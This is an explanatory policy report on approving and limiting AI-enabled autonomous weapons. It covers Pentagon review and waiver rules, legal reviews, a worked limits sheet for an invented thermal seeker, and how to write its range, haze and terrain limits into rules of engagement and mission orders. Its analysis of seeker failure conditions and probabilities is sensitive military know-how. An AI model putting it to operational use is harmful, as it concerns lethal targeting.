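Before a weapon is fielded, the three officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify changes in the environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. The service that owns the weapon must then decide when such changes require more tests. The Department of Defense assigns the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to set standards for this data, but that office has already lost much of its staff. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

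Monitoring is much easier for software that watches video all day than for a munition that destroys itself. The munition's seeker would have to transmit its images before impact, and somebody would have to establish later what each object was. Even if nobody identifies the objects, the service can still compare the conditions in the images with those in the tests. If a third of the vehicles in the returned images were under nets of a kind that no test included, the test results no longer cover how troops use the weapon.

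When the true identities are known, the number of errors can help decide when to suspend approval. Suppose returned images show how the seekers classified 40 harmless vehicles, each on a separate approach. If the true misidentification rate were 1%, one or more wrong labels would occur about 33% of the time, two or more about 6% of the time, and three or more less than 1% of the time. One wrong label is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but three would justify suspending the approval until someone can explain them.

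### Waivers for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The Department of Defense doesn't define urgent need or set a time limit. The waiver covers the two senior reviews and the list of things the reviewers must verify. The duties to test the weapon, monitor it and review its legality also appear elsewhere in the directive, so on paper they still apply.

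Congress has gradually asked for more information about the process. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces the requirements through successive National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that set defence policy. The 2024 act calls for a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. The 2025 act requires yearly reports through 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved or deployed. Under the 2026 act, the Pentagon must tell the defence committees about a waiver within 30 days, identifying the weapon and giving the reason and expected duration.

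Basumallik and colleagues point out that a waiver can last longer than expected without a new notice, and recommend requiring one. A waiver should also have its own list of permitted conditions. A weapon rushed into a war has probably had the least testing, so its limits should be narrower than those of a weapon that went through the full process.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but there was no public sign of a new directive by early December. An update could exist without public notice, since the law requires only a briefing to Congress. The latest known version is from 2023 and includes a test of whether a modified weapon would "substantially differ".

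The memorandum calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing of AI systems. It defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", which assumes that someone has stated those conditions. Robustness, however, includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions. The White House also wanted standard test methods for national security AI within 120 days, and these could supply some of the numbers that the directive lacks.

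In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Pentagon is also in a hurry to organise its drone forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, says he expects any policy to be out of date within six months and wants it to account for what adversaries are building.

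Maven's recovery in Ukraine after retraining supports part of this case, because a review that delayed the new version for months would have left soldiers with the version that failed in snow.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter to Hegseth. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. An adversary would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked Hegseth to answer questions by June 26, including whether allies had been briefed about autonomous weapons in their territory.

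Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, and that the directive was written to adapt to new technology. In the same article, a defence official said that a human operator has always been "in the loop" under the directive. This is misleading, because the directive allows weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a person's decision to launch the weapon can meet that standard.

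Some of the disagreement would be easier to resolve if the directive treated retraining a model differently from extending its use to new conditions. A retrained seeker that passes its old tests could return to service within days if it is used only in its old cells. Using it in snow would require new tests, however fast the review, because nobody has shown that it works there.

### The Senate's proposals

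The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence act on June 10, 2026. Liang reports that the draft would put the directive's review process into law and add criteria for testing. It would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind their target selection, and the Pentagon to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository may be the most useful part for judging an envelope, because a near miss shows where the seeker is weak before anyone dies, and several services could learn from the same event.

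The draft doesn't mention waivers, and Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear whether the existing waiver process would survive. The House committee's version is looser because it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and let it decide most of the content. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate vote to move towards debating the bill failed on July 14, by 50 votes to 46.

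### British and NATO guidance

Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, including weapons, and makes named senior officers answerable for responsible use throughout a system's life. The level of scrutiny depends mainly on how risky a use is, whereas the American senior review depends on whether the weapon selects its own targets. A seeker classed as semi-autonomous under American policy could therefore still receive close scrutiny in Britain.

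NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One calls for "explicit, well-defined use cases" and for testing within them throughout a system's life. It is almost identical to a principle in the American directive. A well-defined use case resembles an ODD, but "detecting armoured vehicles" could pass as one without mentioning range, haze or snow. The principles also leave approval to each member state.

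Allies can't simply rely on one another's approvals. As the 1997 radar tests showed, recognition software can mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. If the example seeker's testers never tested it on a particular ally's fighting vehicles, nobody knows how often it would mistake them for targets. A new coalition partner can therefore make the test results incomplete, even when the weather and terrain stay the same.

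### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its Department of Defense requires legal reviews of new weapons.

A validity envelope gives the lawyers reviewing a weapon evidence about the circumstances in which it could lawfully be used. One of their main questions is whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. For a learned model, the answer may be yes on open farmland and unknown in a town. Lawyers can't make that distinction if they see only one score pooled across all conditions. With separate results for each set of conditions, they could approve the weapon for farmland and withhold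 approval for towns.

The American requirement for legal review is broader than the rule for senior review in that it covers modifications to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the directive doesn't limit it to substantial changes. It would therefore apply to a modified seeker that never needed the three officials' approval. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), published in 2006, also advises states to review a weapon again when they modify it. Neither document makes clear whether retraining counts as a modification. Article 36 sets no procedure or expiry date for reviews. It also doesn't oblige states to publish their findings, so it is hard to tell how thoroughly they review learned models.

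### Limits on targets, area and duration

In 2021, the ICRC proposed new international rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, limiting the duration, area and scale of use, and allowing use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

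Some of these ideas have entered the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023, the group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit a weapon's types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. States have much the same room to interpret "when necessary" as the Pentagon has to interpret "substantially".

The proposed limits cover different ground from a typical ODD, since they don't mention haze, viewing angle or a dirty lens. They reduce the harm from errors that remain inside the envelope. Suppose the seeker mislabels 1% of harmless vehicles, and there are three such vehicles in each square kilometre. A search of ten square kilometres passes over 30 of them, and the chance of at least one wrong label is

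$$1-0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

In a search of two square kilometres with six vehicles, the chance is about 6%. The network is equally accurate in both searches. A time limit also helps because the planner's information about haze and traffic becomes less reliable by the hour.

On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, as The Science Diplomat reported that month. Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. Any limits will probably come too late for weapons already in development, so governments will have to set limits through national approvals for now.

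### Events that should reopen an approval

For the example seeker, the officials could write these events into the approval itself:

- The developers change the network's weights, the image processing or the camera. The new version stays out of service until it passes the stored tests.
- Commanders want to use the seeker in conditions outside the 72 approved cells, or against a new type of target. This needs new trials and a new senior decision.
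- Civilian or friendly vehicles that the tests didn't include become common in the area, for example because another country joins the coalition.
- The enemy adopts a decoy or another countermeasure that the red team never tried.
- Errors in service become unlikely at the approved rate, such as three wrong labels among 40 harmless vehicles.
- Monitoring data stop arriving, so that nobody can tell whether any of these things has happened.
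- A waiver reaches its end date.

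## Telling commanders and planners what the limits are

A commander with an hour to plan an attack can't study 72 approved test cells. The commander needs to know whether today's conditions are inside the envelope, how well the seeker performs there, how it tends to fail outside it, and how certain these assessments are. A single accuracy figure provides none of this, and it doesn't show whether the testers ran 50 trials or 50,000.

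A Department of Defense directive requires training that helps operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a weapon's autonomy, including when an enemy interferes with it. Senior commanders must also use such weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval. The directive doesn't specify how to present the limits.

*From Reliability to Fit*, from the US Army War College, describes trust in military AI as largely a matter of proven reliability under expected conditions of use. It calls this standard fine for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle check an identification and retrain a faulty model. That argument is weaker for a munition, because it may strike before anyone can check its identification. The person who launches it therefore has to know the expected conditions in advance.

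### Weapon-effectiveness tables

Armed forces have long given planners estimates of what a weapon will do. The American ones are the Joint Munitions Effectiveness Manuals, which now include planning software. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report by the Pentagon's test office, explains that strike authorities use these tools to estimate the type and number of weapons they need while limiting civilian casualties. In the simplest case, if one weapon has a probability $p$ of destroying the target, then $n$ weapons have a probability of

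$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 60%, three weapons have about a 94% chance.

The formula assumes the weapons fail independently. Three seekers with the same network, looking at the same tank under the same camouflage net, will probably make the same mistake. If every failure occurred because the network could not recognise that particular tank, the second and third munitions would add nothing, and the chance would stay at 60%. The calculation also takes the attacker's chosen target as given, so it does not include the probability that a munition will select a bus instead.

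These tools could still be a good place to keep data on learned models. DOT&E reports that they already cover lasers, cyber operations and jamming, and that forces use the air-combat model daily for planning and debriefing.

### Launch regions in the cockpit

Fighter pilots get a more immediate display. It shows the region from which a missile can reach its target, often as a scale with minimum and maximum ranges and a marker for the current range. It updates as the aircraft and target move, and the pilot doesn't have to do any aerodynamic calculations.

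Designers still have to decide how much of the region to draw. In two experiments, Stedmon and Selcon compared a full British display with alternatives that used one axis, two axes or a circle. They measured response times, errors, memory and situational awareness, and concluded that the alternatives may well be useful.

A display like this works because the aircraft can measure or estimate most of what determines the missile's reach, and engineers can calculate the boundary from the physics of flight. It would suit the example seeker's limits on range and look-down angle, but not concealment, which nobody can measure before the attack. A network may also have gaps in the middle of its envelope that no physical calculation predicts. A pilot might take "in range" to mean "safe to fire", when the display shows only that the missile can reach the target.

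### Predicting infrared performance from the weather

The closest precedent is TAWS, American software that predicts how far away an infrared sensor will detect a target. *Operational Assessment of Target Acquisition Weapons Software (TAWS) Prediction Performance* (Hernandez, 2006) describes where its inputs come from. Intelligence staff describe the target and the ground, aircrew describe the sensor and flight, and weather staff provide 24 hours of weather data. The software predicts the temperature difference between target and ground, reduces it to account for the air in between, and finds the range at which the sensor can no longer detect that difference.

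A simplified version, which ignores the target's size, shows how these inputs combine. If $\Delta T_0$ is the temperature difference at the target, $D$ is the smallest difference the sensor can detect, and $s$ is the share of the signal that survives each kilometre of air, then the detection range in kilometres is

$$R = \frac{\ln(\Delta T_0/D)}{\ln(1/s)}$$

Suppose the sensor needs an apparent temperature difference of 1 degree. It could detect a tank 10 degrees warmer than the ground from 10.3 km away in air that passes 80% of the signal per kilometre, but only from 3.3 km in air that passes 50%. If rain has cooled the tank to only 2 degrees warmer than the ground, those ranges fall to 3.1 km and 1 km.

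*Target Acquisition Weather Software (TAWS)*, a summary by the software's developers, describes how the software can repeat its prediction for different times, approach directions and sensor heights. A crew could use the results to choose an hour when it can detect a missile launcher from outside the launcher's range.

Hernandez compared the predictions with 16 sightings of a parked T-62 tank in Nevada in late 2004. For the sensor's wide view, which crews use to find a warm spot, the predicted range was too short in 14 cases and too long in two, by 6% and 21%. The average error was −21.6%. The largest error was on December 9, when the software predicted 3.8 nautical miles and the crew detected the tank from 8.8. Hernandez used observed weather, so a wrong forecast could add more error.

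Predicting too short a detection range can be unsafe when a seeker chooses its own target, because the seeker can also detect other warm objects from further away than predicted. With a fixed angle of view, increasing the range from 3.8 to 8.8 miles lets it search more than five times as much ground.

Planners also need to know which program produced a prediction. In *Evaluation of Tactical Decision Aid Programs for Prediction of Field Performance*, Goksin gave two programs the same inputs. One always predicted longer ranges, and it was more accurate because it modelled the target better.

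TAWS can help a planner decide whether the seeker will pick up a vehicle, but a bus with a hot engine is as easy to detect as a tank. Predicting how the recogniser will label the vehicle requires a performance model of the recogniser. Ross and colleagues point out that the information such a model can use depends on its purpose. In a simulation, the model can take the object's true identity as an input, and during a mission it can use the sensor signal and match scores. A planner has none of this information before launch and must rely on conditions such as range, haze and ground cover. Even with a very good performance model, the prediction will therefore be an average over many possible scenes.

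### Do people use the limits they are given?

The most relevant experiment used a task much like the seeker's. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, had 236 US Army cadets at West Point classify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and the cadets could change theirs. The researchers described the adviser as either an algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested "under these conditions" or still undergoing testing.

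Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been tested and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. In a comparison group of 702 young civilians with some university education, the rates were almost equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%. A brief statement about testing therefore influenced the cadets, which is encouraging for anyone writing a limits sheet. But it couldn't have improved their answers, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of what they had said about testing. The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's summary tables give overall rates about twice as high as those in its text.

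After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong advice about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for civilians. The adjustment matters because people who can't do a task have more reason to take advice, and the civilians got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, while the cadets got 77%.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the algorithm in about 45% of trials. This probably overstates their distrust, because the researchers counted a failure to switch answers as a rejection. The count covers 516 cadet trials. Five easy rounds per cadet, with an algorithm in four out of nine, would give about 524 trials, so the 516 must include many in which the cadet had already chosen the right answer and had no reason to switch.

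Two larger experiments also found more distrust than blind trust. Schneier (2026) reproduces the abstract of the study in *AI for Military Support*. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a replica of a real targeting aid. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap, which shows that information can increase acceptance. A limits sheet also has to make people refuse to use a seeker in the wrong conditions, and this result doesn't show that information can do that.

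Operators could also get used to the seeker working and neglect the sheet. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more errors from over-relying on software when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the seeker succeed on farmland all summer may stop checking the sheet by autumn.

The wording and layout of the limits also matter. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises civilian research in which hedged answers made people accept AI advice less often without making them more accurate. A warning that the seeker "may be less reliable in poor conditions" could have the same effect, because it doesn't help anyone judge when the seeker is reliable. In other work the paper summarises, feedback on an AI's performance influenced people more than its stated confidence did, even when that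 confidence was accurate. Planners might therefore learn more from spending an hour guessing the seeker's outputs on recorded approaches and seeing where it failed than from a lecture about its limits.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) tested two ways of showing recognition software's confidence in each target on a military map. Labels that were always visible gave users better situational awareness than dots they had to hover over. The test had few users and only two designs, but the result fits the common-sense expectation that people miss information they have to look for.

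Commanders shouldn't count on a person to catch the seeker's errors in bad conditions, because those conditions may also affect the person. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* reports an older live-fire experiment in which twelve military police officers decided whether to shoot at friendly or enemy targets. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light and used an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The goggles had a statistically significant effect even in this small group.

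### A limits sheet for the example seeker

The invented sheet below condenses the seeker's specification and test results into half a page.

Thermal seeker, software version 4. Do not use this sheet with any other version.

| Group | Conditions | What to expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested and adequate | Farmland: 0.5 to 3 km in clear air, 0.5 to 2 km in haze | Recognises at least 9 in 10 targets. Labels fewer than 1 in 100 harmless objects as targets. | 299 trials per cell with no harmless object labelled as a target |
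| Tested and inadequate | Farmland: haze, 2 to 3 km | Misses about 4 in 10 targets | 10 screening trials per cell |
| Tested and inadequate | Farmland: any air, 3 to 4 km | Misses or mislabels about 1 in 6 targets | 10 screening trials per cell |
| Tested and inadequate | Scrub: any range | Labels about 1 in 14 harmless vehicles as targets | 10 screening trials per cell |
| Untested | Snow, fog, rain, smoke, forest, towns, and vehicles not on the attached list | Unknown. Confidence scores may still be high. | None |

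- Clear air passes at least 80% of the thermal signal per kilometre. Haze passes 50% to 80%.
- If the seeker passes ten harmless vehicles in adequate conditions, the chance that it labels at least one as a target could be nearly 10%.
- Treat any condition that is not on this sheet as untested.

Range and haze share a line because the range limit depends on the haze. The sheet includes the note about ten vehicles because "fewer than 1 in 100" may sound negligible to a planner who hasn't considered how many vehicles are on a road. It leaves out look-down angle and concealment because the seeker passed at every level in the specification, and a busy planner doesn't need limits that make no difference. Those levels stop at 60 degrees and at half the vehicle hidden, so the attached list should give both figures.

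The evidence column helps a commander judge how far to trust each line. Ten trials can expose a serious weakness, but they are too few to show that the seeker is reliable in a given condition. Even if the seeker had made no errors in ten trials, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If the sheet reported only "no errors found", a commander couldn't tell whether that result came from ten trials or 299.

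### Why "untested" and "inadequate" need separate lines

Keeping the last two groups separate is useful, even though the seeker isn't approved for either, because a commander can do more with a known failure than an unknown one. In haze between 2 and 3 km, the seeker misses about 4 in 10 targets, so an attack would probably waste some munitions. Bringing the seeker closer would solve the problem. In scrub it attacks lorries, and neither a shorter range nor more munitions would help. In snow, nobody knows which kind of error to expect.

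The testers found that the seeker labels harmless vehicles as targets in scrub. If the sheet listed all these conditions as "not approved", an officer under pressure might assume that nobody had tested the seeker there.

Rating the seeker "inadequate" in snow would cause a different problem. If a unit used it in snow anyway and hit three tanks with three munitions, the troops might decide that the sheet was too cautious and start to ignore the line about scrub as well. Three hits are weak evidence, since a seeker that fails half the time would still hit three out of three one time in eight. But the troops would be right that nobody had shown the seeker to be inadequate in snow.

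The two groups also need different work. Developers have to improve the model before it can be used in scrub, whereas a test may be enough for snow. A unit that expects snow could fly a seeker on a drone past 30 different harmless vehicles in those conditions. If the model labelled none of them as a target, its error rate in snow would probably be below about 10%. That limit is still far from the 1% standard, but the result would justify booking a full set of trials.

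None of these experiments compared the words "untested" and "inadequate", so it isn't clear that officers would treat them differently. Researchers could easily find out by adding a third description to the West Point experiment, saying that the adviser had failed its tests under these conditions. Until then, a commander who wants the two groups treated differently will have to specify the difference in orders.

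## Writing the limits into rules of engagement and mission orders

The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US operations in a region or a function such as special operations, to use these weapons "in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification", operator training, doctrine, tactics and approval. Commanders at that level can't check the haze over a particular field, so they have to pass the duty down through orders, and the directive doesn't specify which ones. Rules of engagement are the best place for limits that should hold for a whole campaign, and mission orders are better for limits that change with the weather. Most of the figures behind these limits can stay in a technical manual.

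Commanders could read "consistent with testing" as allowing the example seeker only where it passed its tests, or as ruling it out only where it failed. Both readings would keep it out of scrub, where it did badly in testing, but they differ on snow, where nobody has tested it. Commanders have a duty to follow the approval, which settles the question if it lists the 72 cells but not if it only mentions "ground combat in Europe". Orders should therefore state that untested conditions are off limits.

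### The layers of orders

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that state when, where, against whom and with how much force troops may act. Several other kinds of order rank below them, and some can change much faster.

| Layer | What it is | When it changes | A limit for the example seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROE | Permissions and bans that national authorities approve | After a formal request | No attacks on infantry fighting vehicles |
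| Special instructions | Details for aircrews that accompany the daily schedule of air missions | Daily, if necessary | Only munitions with software version 4 |
| Mission order | The task, time and place of one operation | For each mission | Maximum range in this morning's haze |
| Control measures on the map | Shared lines and zones, such as no-fire areas | When units or civilians move | A search area that contains only farmland |
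| Weapon control status | A short command that tightens or loosens permission to fire | Within minutes | "Hold" when fog arrives |
| Weapon settings | Values that the crew loads into the munition | Until launch | Search area, target types and maximum range |

Weapon control status comes from air defence. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. If fog came in suddenly, "hold" would work well for the seeker because it takes seconds to send. "Tight" is less useful unless the order also defines what counts as identification. If the network's own label counts, "tight" adds almost no restriction, since the seeker already attacks only vehicles it has labelled as targets.

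### Which limits belong in ROE

Armed forces usually keep their real ROE secret, so the best public models are handbooks. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers a menu of numbered rules on subjects such as identifying targets and using air-to-surface munitions. Some rules have the word "SPECIFY" where the drafter fills in a detail such as a range, a type of weapon or a nationality. The US Naval War College's *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* is a similar guide for national and multinational forces.

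A drafter could use this format to write "no attacks beyond 2 km in haze" as a rule of engagement. But Cole and colleagues also want rules to be succinct and to avoid giving tactical instructions. Changing a rule takes three messages, to request the change, authorise it and put it into effect, and the haze could easily clear before headquarters replied.

A commander may tighten the ROE but may not loosen them, so any limit in the ROE should be the loosest that the test results could support, and mission orders should tighten it as necessary. Suppose the drafters set a maximum range of 2 km because the air was hazy that week. On the first clear day, a brigade couldn't use the seeker between 2 and 3 km, although it passed its tests at those ranges. If the ROE allowed 3 km, the brigade could reduce the limit to 2 km every hazy morning.

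A lasting ban on a class of target fits ROE much better. Suppose an ally joins the campaign with infantry fighting vehicles that the seeker was never tested on. A ban on using the seeker against any infantry fighting vehicle would be short and apply in all weather, and local commanders shouldn't be able to lift it. Crews could then delete that class from the munition's target list. The seeker might still label one of the ally's fighting vehicles as a tank, so planners would also have to keep the search area away from the ally's units.

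Under the approach that Cole and colleagues take, commanders must assume they have no authority for an action that the ROE don't address, apart from self-defence. This default resembles the seeker's restrictive specification, but it applies to actions rather than conditions, so a rule that permits air-to-surface munitions could be taken to permit the seeker in snow. Adding one sentence would close the gap: "Use the seeker only in conditions that its current limits sheet lists as tested and adequate." An officer with the right authority would then have to approve each new edition of the sheet, because otherwise the developers could in effect rewrite the ROE by issuing one.

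Drafters can also reserve a rule so that only a named commander can activate it. That would suit a riskier use inside the envelope, such as a search over farmland at harvest time, when many tractors are out. Reserving a rule wouldn't be a proper way to permit attacks in snow, because the directive's duty applies to the most senior commanders too.

Limits are harder to write for self-defence because, according to Cole and colleagues, ROE for a mission generally don't limit a unit's right to defend itself. A unit under attack in a snowstorm could argue that it may launch the seeker despite the limits sheet. The handbook includes rules that restrict self-defence, but only some countries let commanders impose them. Each country's drafters should decide before winter whether the limits sheet applies in self-defence.

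The handbook's model checklist for planned attacks also has no question about whether the weapon works in the day's conditions. Its ten questions cover matters such as authority, no-strike lists and expected civilian harm. The closest one is whether planners have taken all feasible precautions in choosing their means and methods. A staff using learned weapons could add a question there about whether the day's conditions fall within the weapon's envelope, with an instruction to choose another weapon if they don't.

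### Turning three limits into orders

At Bunker Hill in 1775, an American officer supposedly told his men not to shoot until they saw the whites of the enemy's eyes. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* describes the order as a forerunner of modern ROE and adds, as a joke, that real ones are never so short or plain. The order also set a range limit that a soldier could check without instruments.

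The seeker's limits are harder to check, so each one needs a condition, a source of information, a person who checks it, and an action if the check fails. This invented table translates three of them:

| | Range and haze | Ground | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Attack from 0.5 to 3 km if each kilometre of air passes at least 80% of the thermal signal, or from 0.5 to 2 km if it passes 50% to 80% | The target is on farmland without snow | The munition has version 4 |
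| Source of information | A measurement near the search area, less than an hour old | Imagery less than a week old and a snow report from that morning | The launch console |
| Who checks | The weather officer, who tells the crew chief which range to set | The planner who draws the search area | The crew chief |
| If the check fails | Do not launch below 50% or without a measurement | Redraw the area or cancel the attack | Set the munition aside and report it |
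| Where it goes | Mission order | Mission order and map | Special instructions |

The haze limit requires a measurement because a forecast may be wrong. Suppose that when forecasters predict clear air, they are right 80% of the time, and the air is hazy otherwise. Between 2 and 3 km, the seeker recognises 90% of targets in clear air and 60% in haze. If crews rely on the forecast, the average is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

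The crews would be following their orders, yet the seeker would fall short of its 90% standard. A planner can avoid this by basing every attack on 2 km and allowing 3 km only after a measurement shows clear air. The drawback is that some munitions will have to fly closer than necessary.

The ground limit has to apply to the target's position rather than the munition's, because a camera flying over a field can see vehicles in the scrub beyond it. The limit also depends on how accurately the munition can locate what it sees. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), an account by the Swedish company Scaleout of its drone software, gives errors of 0.5% to 5% for position estimates from single frames. If those are percentages of the distance to the target, the largest error at 3 km is 150 metres. Keeping targets 150 metres inside every edge of a field one kilometre square would rule out about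 half the field. Averaging many frames reduced Scaleout's error to 1 or 2 metres, so a seeker that did the same could use almost all of the field.

The software check matters because Scaleout describes sending updated models to individual drones or whole swarms "without manual intervention". If a unit updated its seekers that way overnight, the crew could be holding a limits sheet for the previous model.

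### Limits that armed forces already use

Public accounts describe limits on location and target type, and requirements for human consent. Tan cites Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s whose sensor largely restricts it to finding and attacking radar transmitters. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. Tan attributes this requirement partly to standard operating procedure, which a commander could change more easily than a sensor.

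In Ukraine, an operator marks the area to attack and the drones set the timing and method among themselves, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*. In FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, one of the people behind the Norwegian army's new swarm describes an arrangement that leaves more of the decision to the operator, who could ask the swarm to find every enemy target in an area and would then decide what to do about them.

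A Ukrainian test near Bakhmut apparently had far looser limits. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports a manufacturer's confirmation that ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Under such an order, only the choice of area protects anyone other than the intended targets.

The most detailed recent case is a January 2026 trial at a snowy test range in Sweden. A BAE Systems drone running Scaleout's software detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People set the parameters and started the mission, and a standby pilot didn't intervene. This account comes from InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), which summarises a TechRadar report.

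The headline of that report, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026), adds that the drone "relied on a human-drawn map". Scaleout's own account of a test at Karlskoga doesn't mention a map. It also names a different aircraft and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), so it may describe another flight. The evidence for the map is therefore second-hand. The headline of *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano to independently pick* (Downing, 2026) describes drones that require "zero external comms", but InternetUA reports that the communications link stayed open throughout the exercise.

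A map like this is a sensible way to turn a commander's decision into a setting, but it limits only where the drone may attack. It would not stop the drone from attacking in heavy fog, which Scaleout writes "challenged our object detection models".

The mission order should also authorize how targets are ranked. Scaleout's software scores every detected object using criteria that people can configure for each mission, and forwards the one with the highest score. Those criteria express a commander's priorities, so someone with authority over targets should approve them. The ranking puts an object first even when no valid target is in view. If a drone's software has wrongly labelled a tractor as a launcher and detects nothing else, the tractor ranks first. The order therefore needs a list of permitted targets and a minimum confidence as well as priorities, though even these wouldn't stop a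 wrong label that was assigned high confidence.

### Old sightings, allies and secrets

A target can move while a weapon is on its way. Tan imagines a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered when the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm is then allowed to hunt for them one by one. In 20 minutes, a tank moving at 30 km an hour could be anywhere within 10 km of where it was seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres.

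A routine-sounding order to "keep searching" could change a weapon's legal status under US policy, because it could mean using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one. Combatant commanders must ensure that nobody does this without the required approval. A mission order can avoid the problem by giving each sighting an expiry time and a small radius, and requiring a new sighting after that.

Orders also become too long to follow. Nobody could use one that listed 72 cells, and every extra line makes a conflict between documents more likely. Cole and colleagues warn staffs to keep guidance on force consistent across a plan, and they suggest short cards for the troops. A card for the seeker might list only the three conditions in the table above, plus the ban on fighting vehicles.

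Allies may have different ROE, which are binding orders in some countries but only guidance in others. Cole and colleagues would rather allies negotiate than adopt a common set of rules that reflects the lowest common denominator, and they recommend a table summarising each country's ROE. Suppose one brigade may let the seeker search on its own, while a neighbouring brigade from another country must have a person approve every target. If an enemy column crosses the boundary between them, crews in both brigades need to know whose rule applies.

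Secrecy makes it harder to write these limits into orders. ROE for real operations usually have the same classification as the operation order, but a weapon's error rates may be more tightly restricted. An order can give an ally the limit without the error rate, such as "no more than 2 km in haze", but this still reveals that haze weakens the seeker, which an enemy could exploit with smoke. Crews who don't know the reason for a limit may also be quicker to ignore it.

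Finally, a crew may read a limit as permission. In clear air, over farmland and with the right software version, the seeker should perform as it did in testing, but an attack may still be unlawful or unwise. The road through the field may be full of tractors, for example, and the seeker could mislabel any of them. "Do not launch unless" is safer wording than "you may launch if", and the order should add that the other targeting rules still apply. Even after an attack passes the handbook's whole checklist, planners have to keep watching and reassess it if circumstances change.

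### The case for leaving limits in the manual

Some officers would object to putting these limits in ROE or mission orders. Pilots learn a bomb's release speeds and heights from technical manuals, and ROE don't repeat them. Cole and colleagues themselves call the tactical use of approved ROE "a matter of command judgment". Technical limits can also become binding through the directive, which requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow weapon system safety rules. Those rules deal with significant risks of accidental death, injury and damage.

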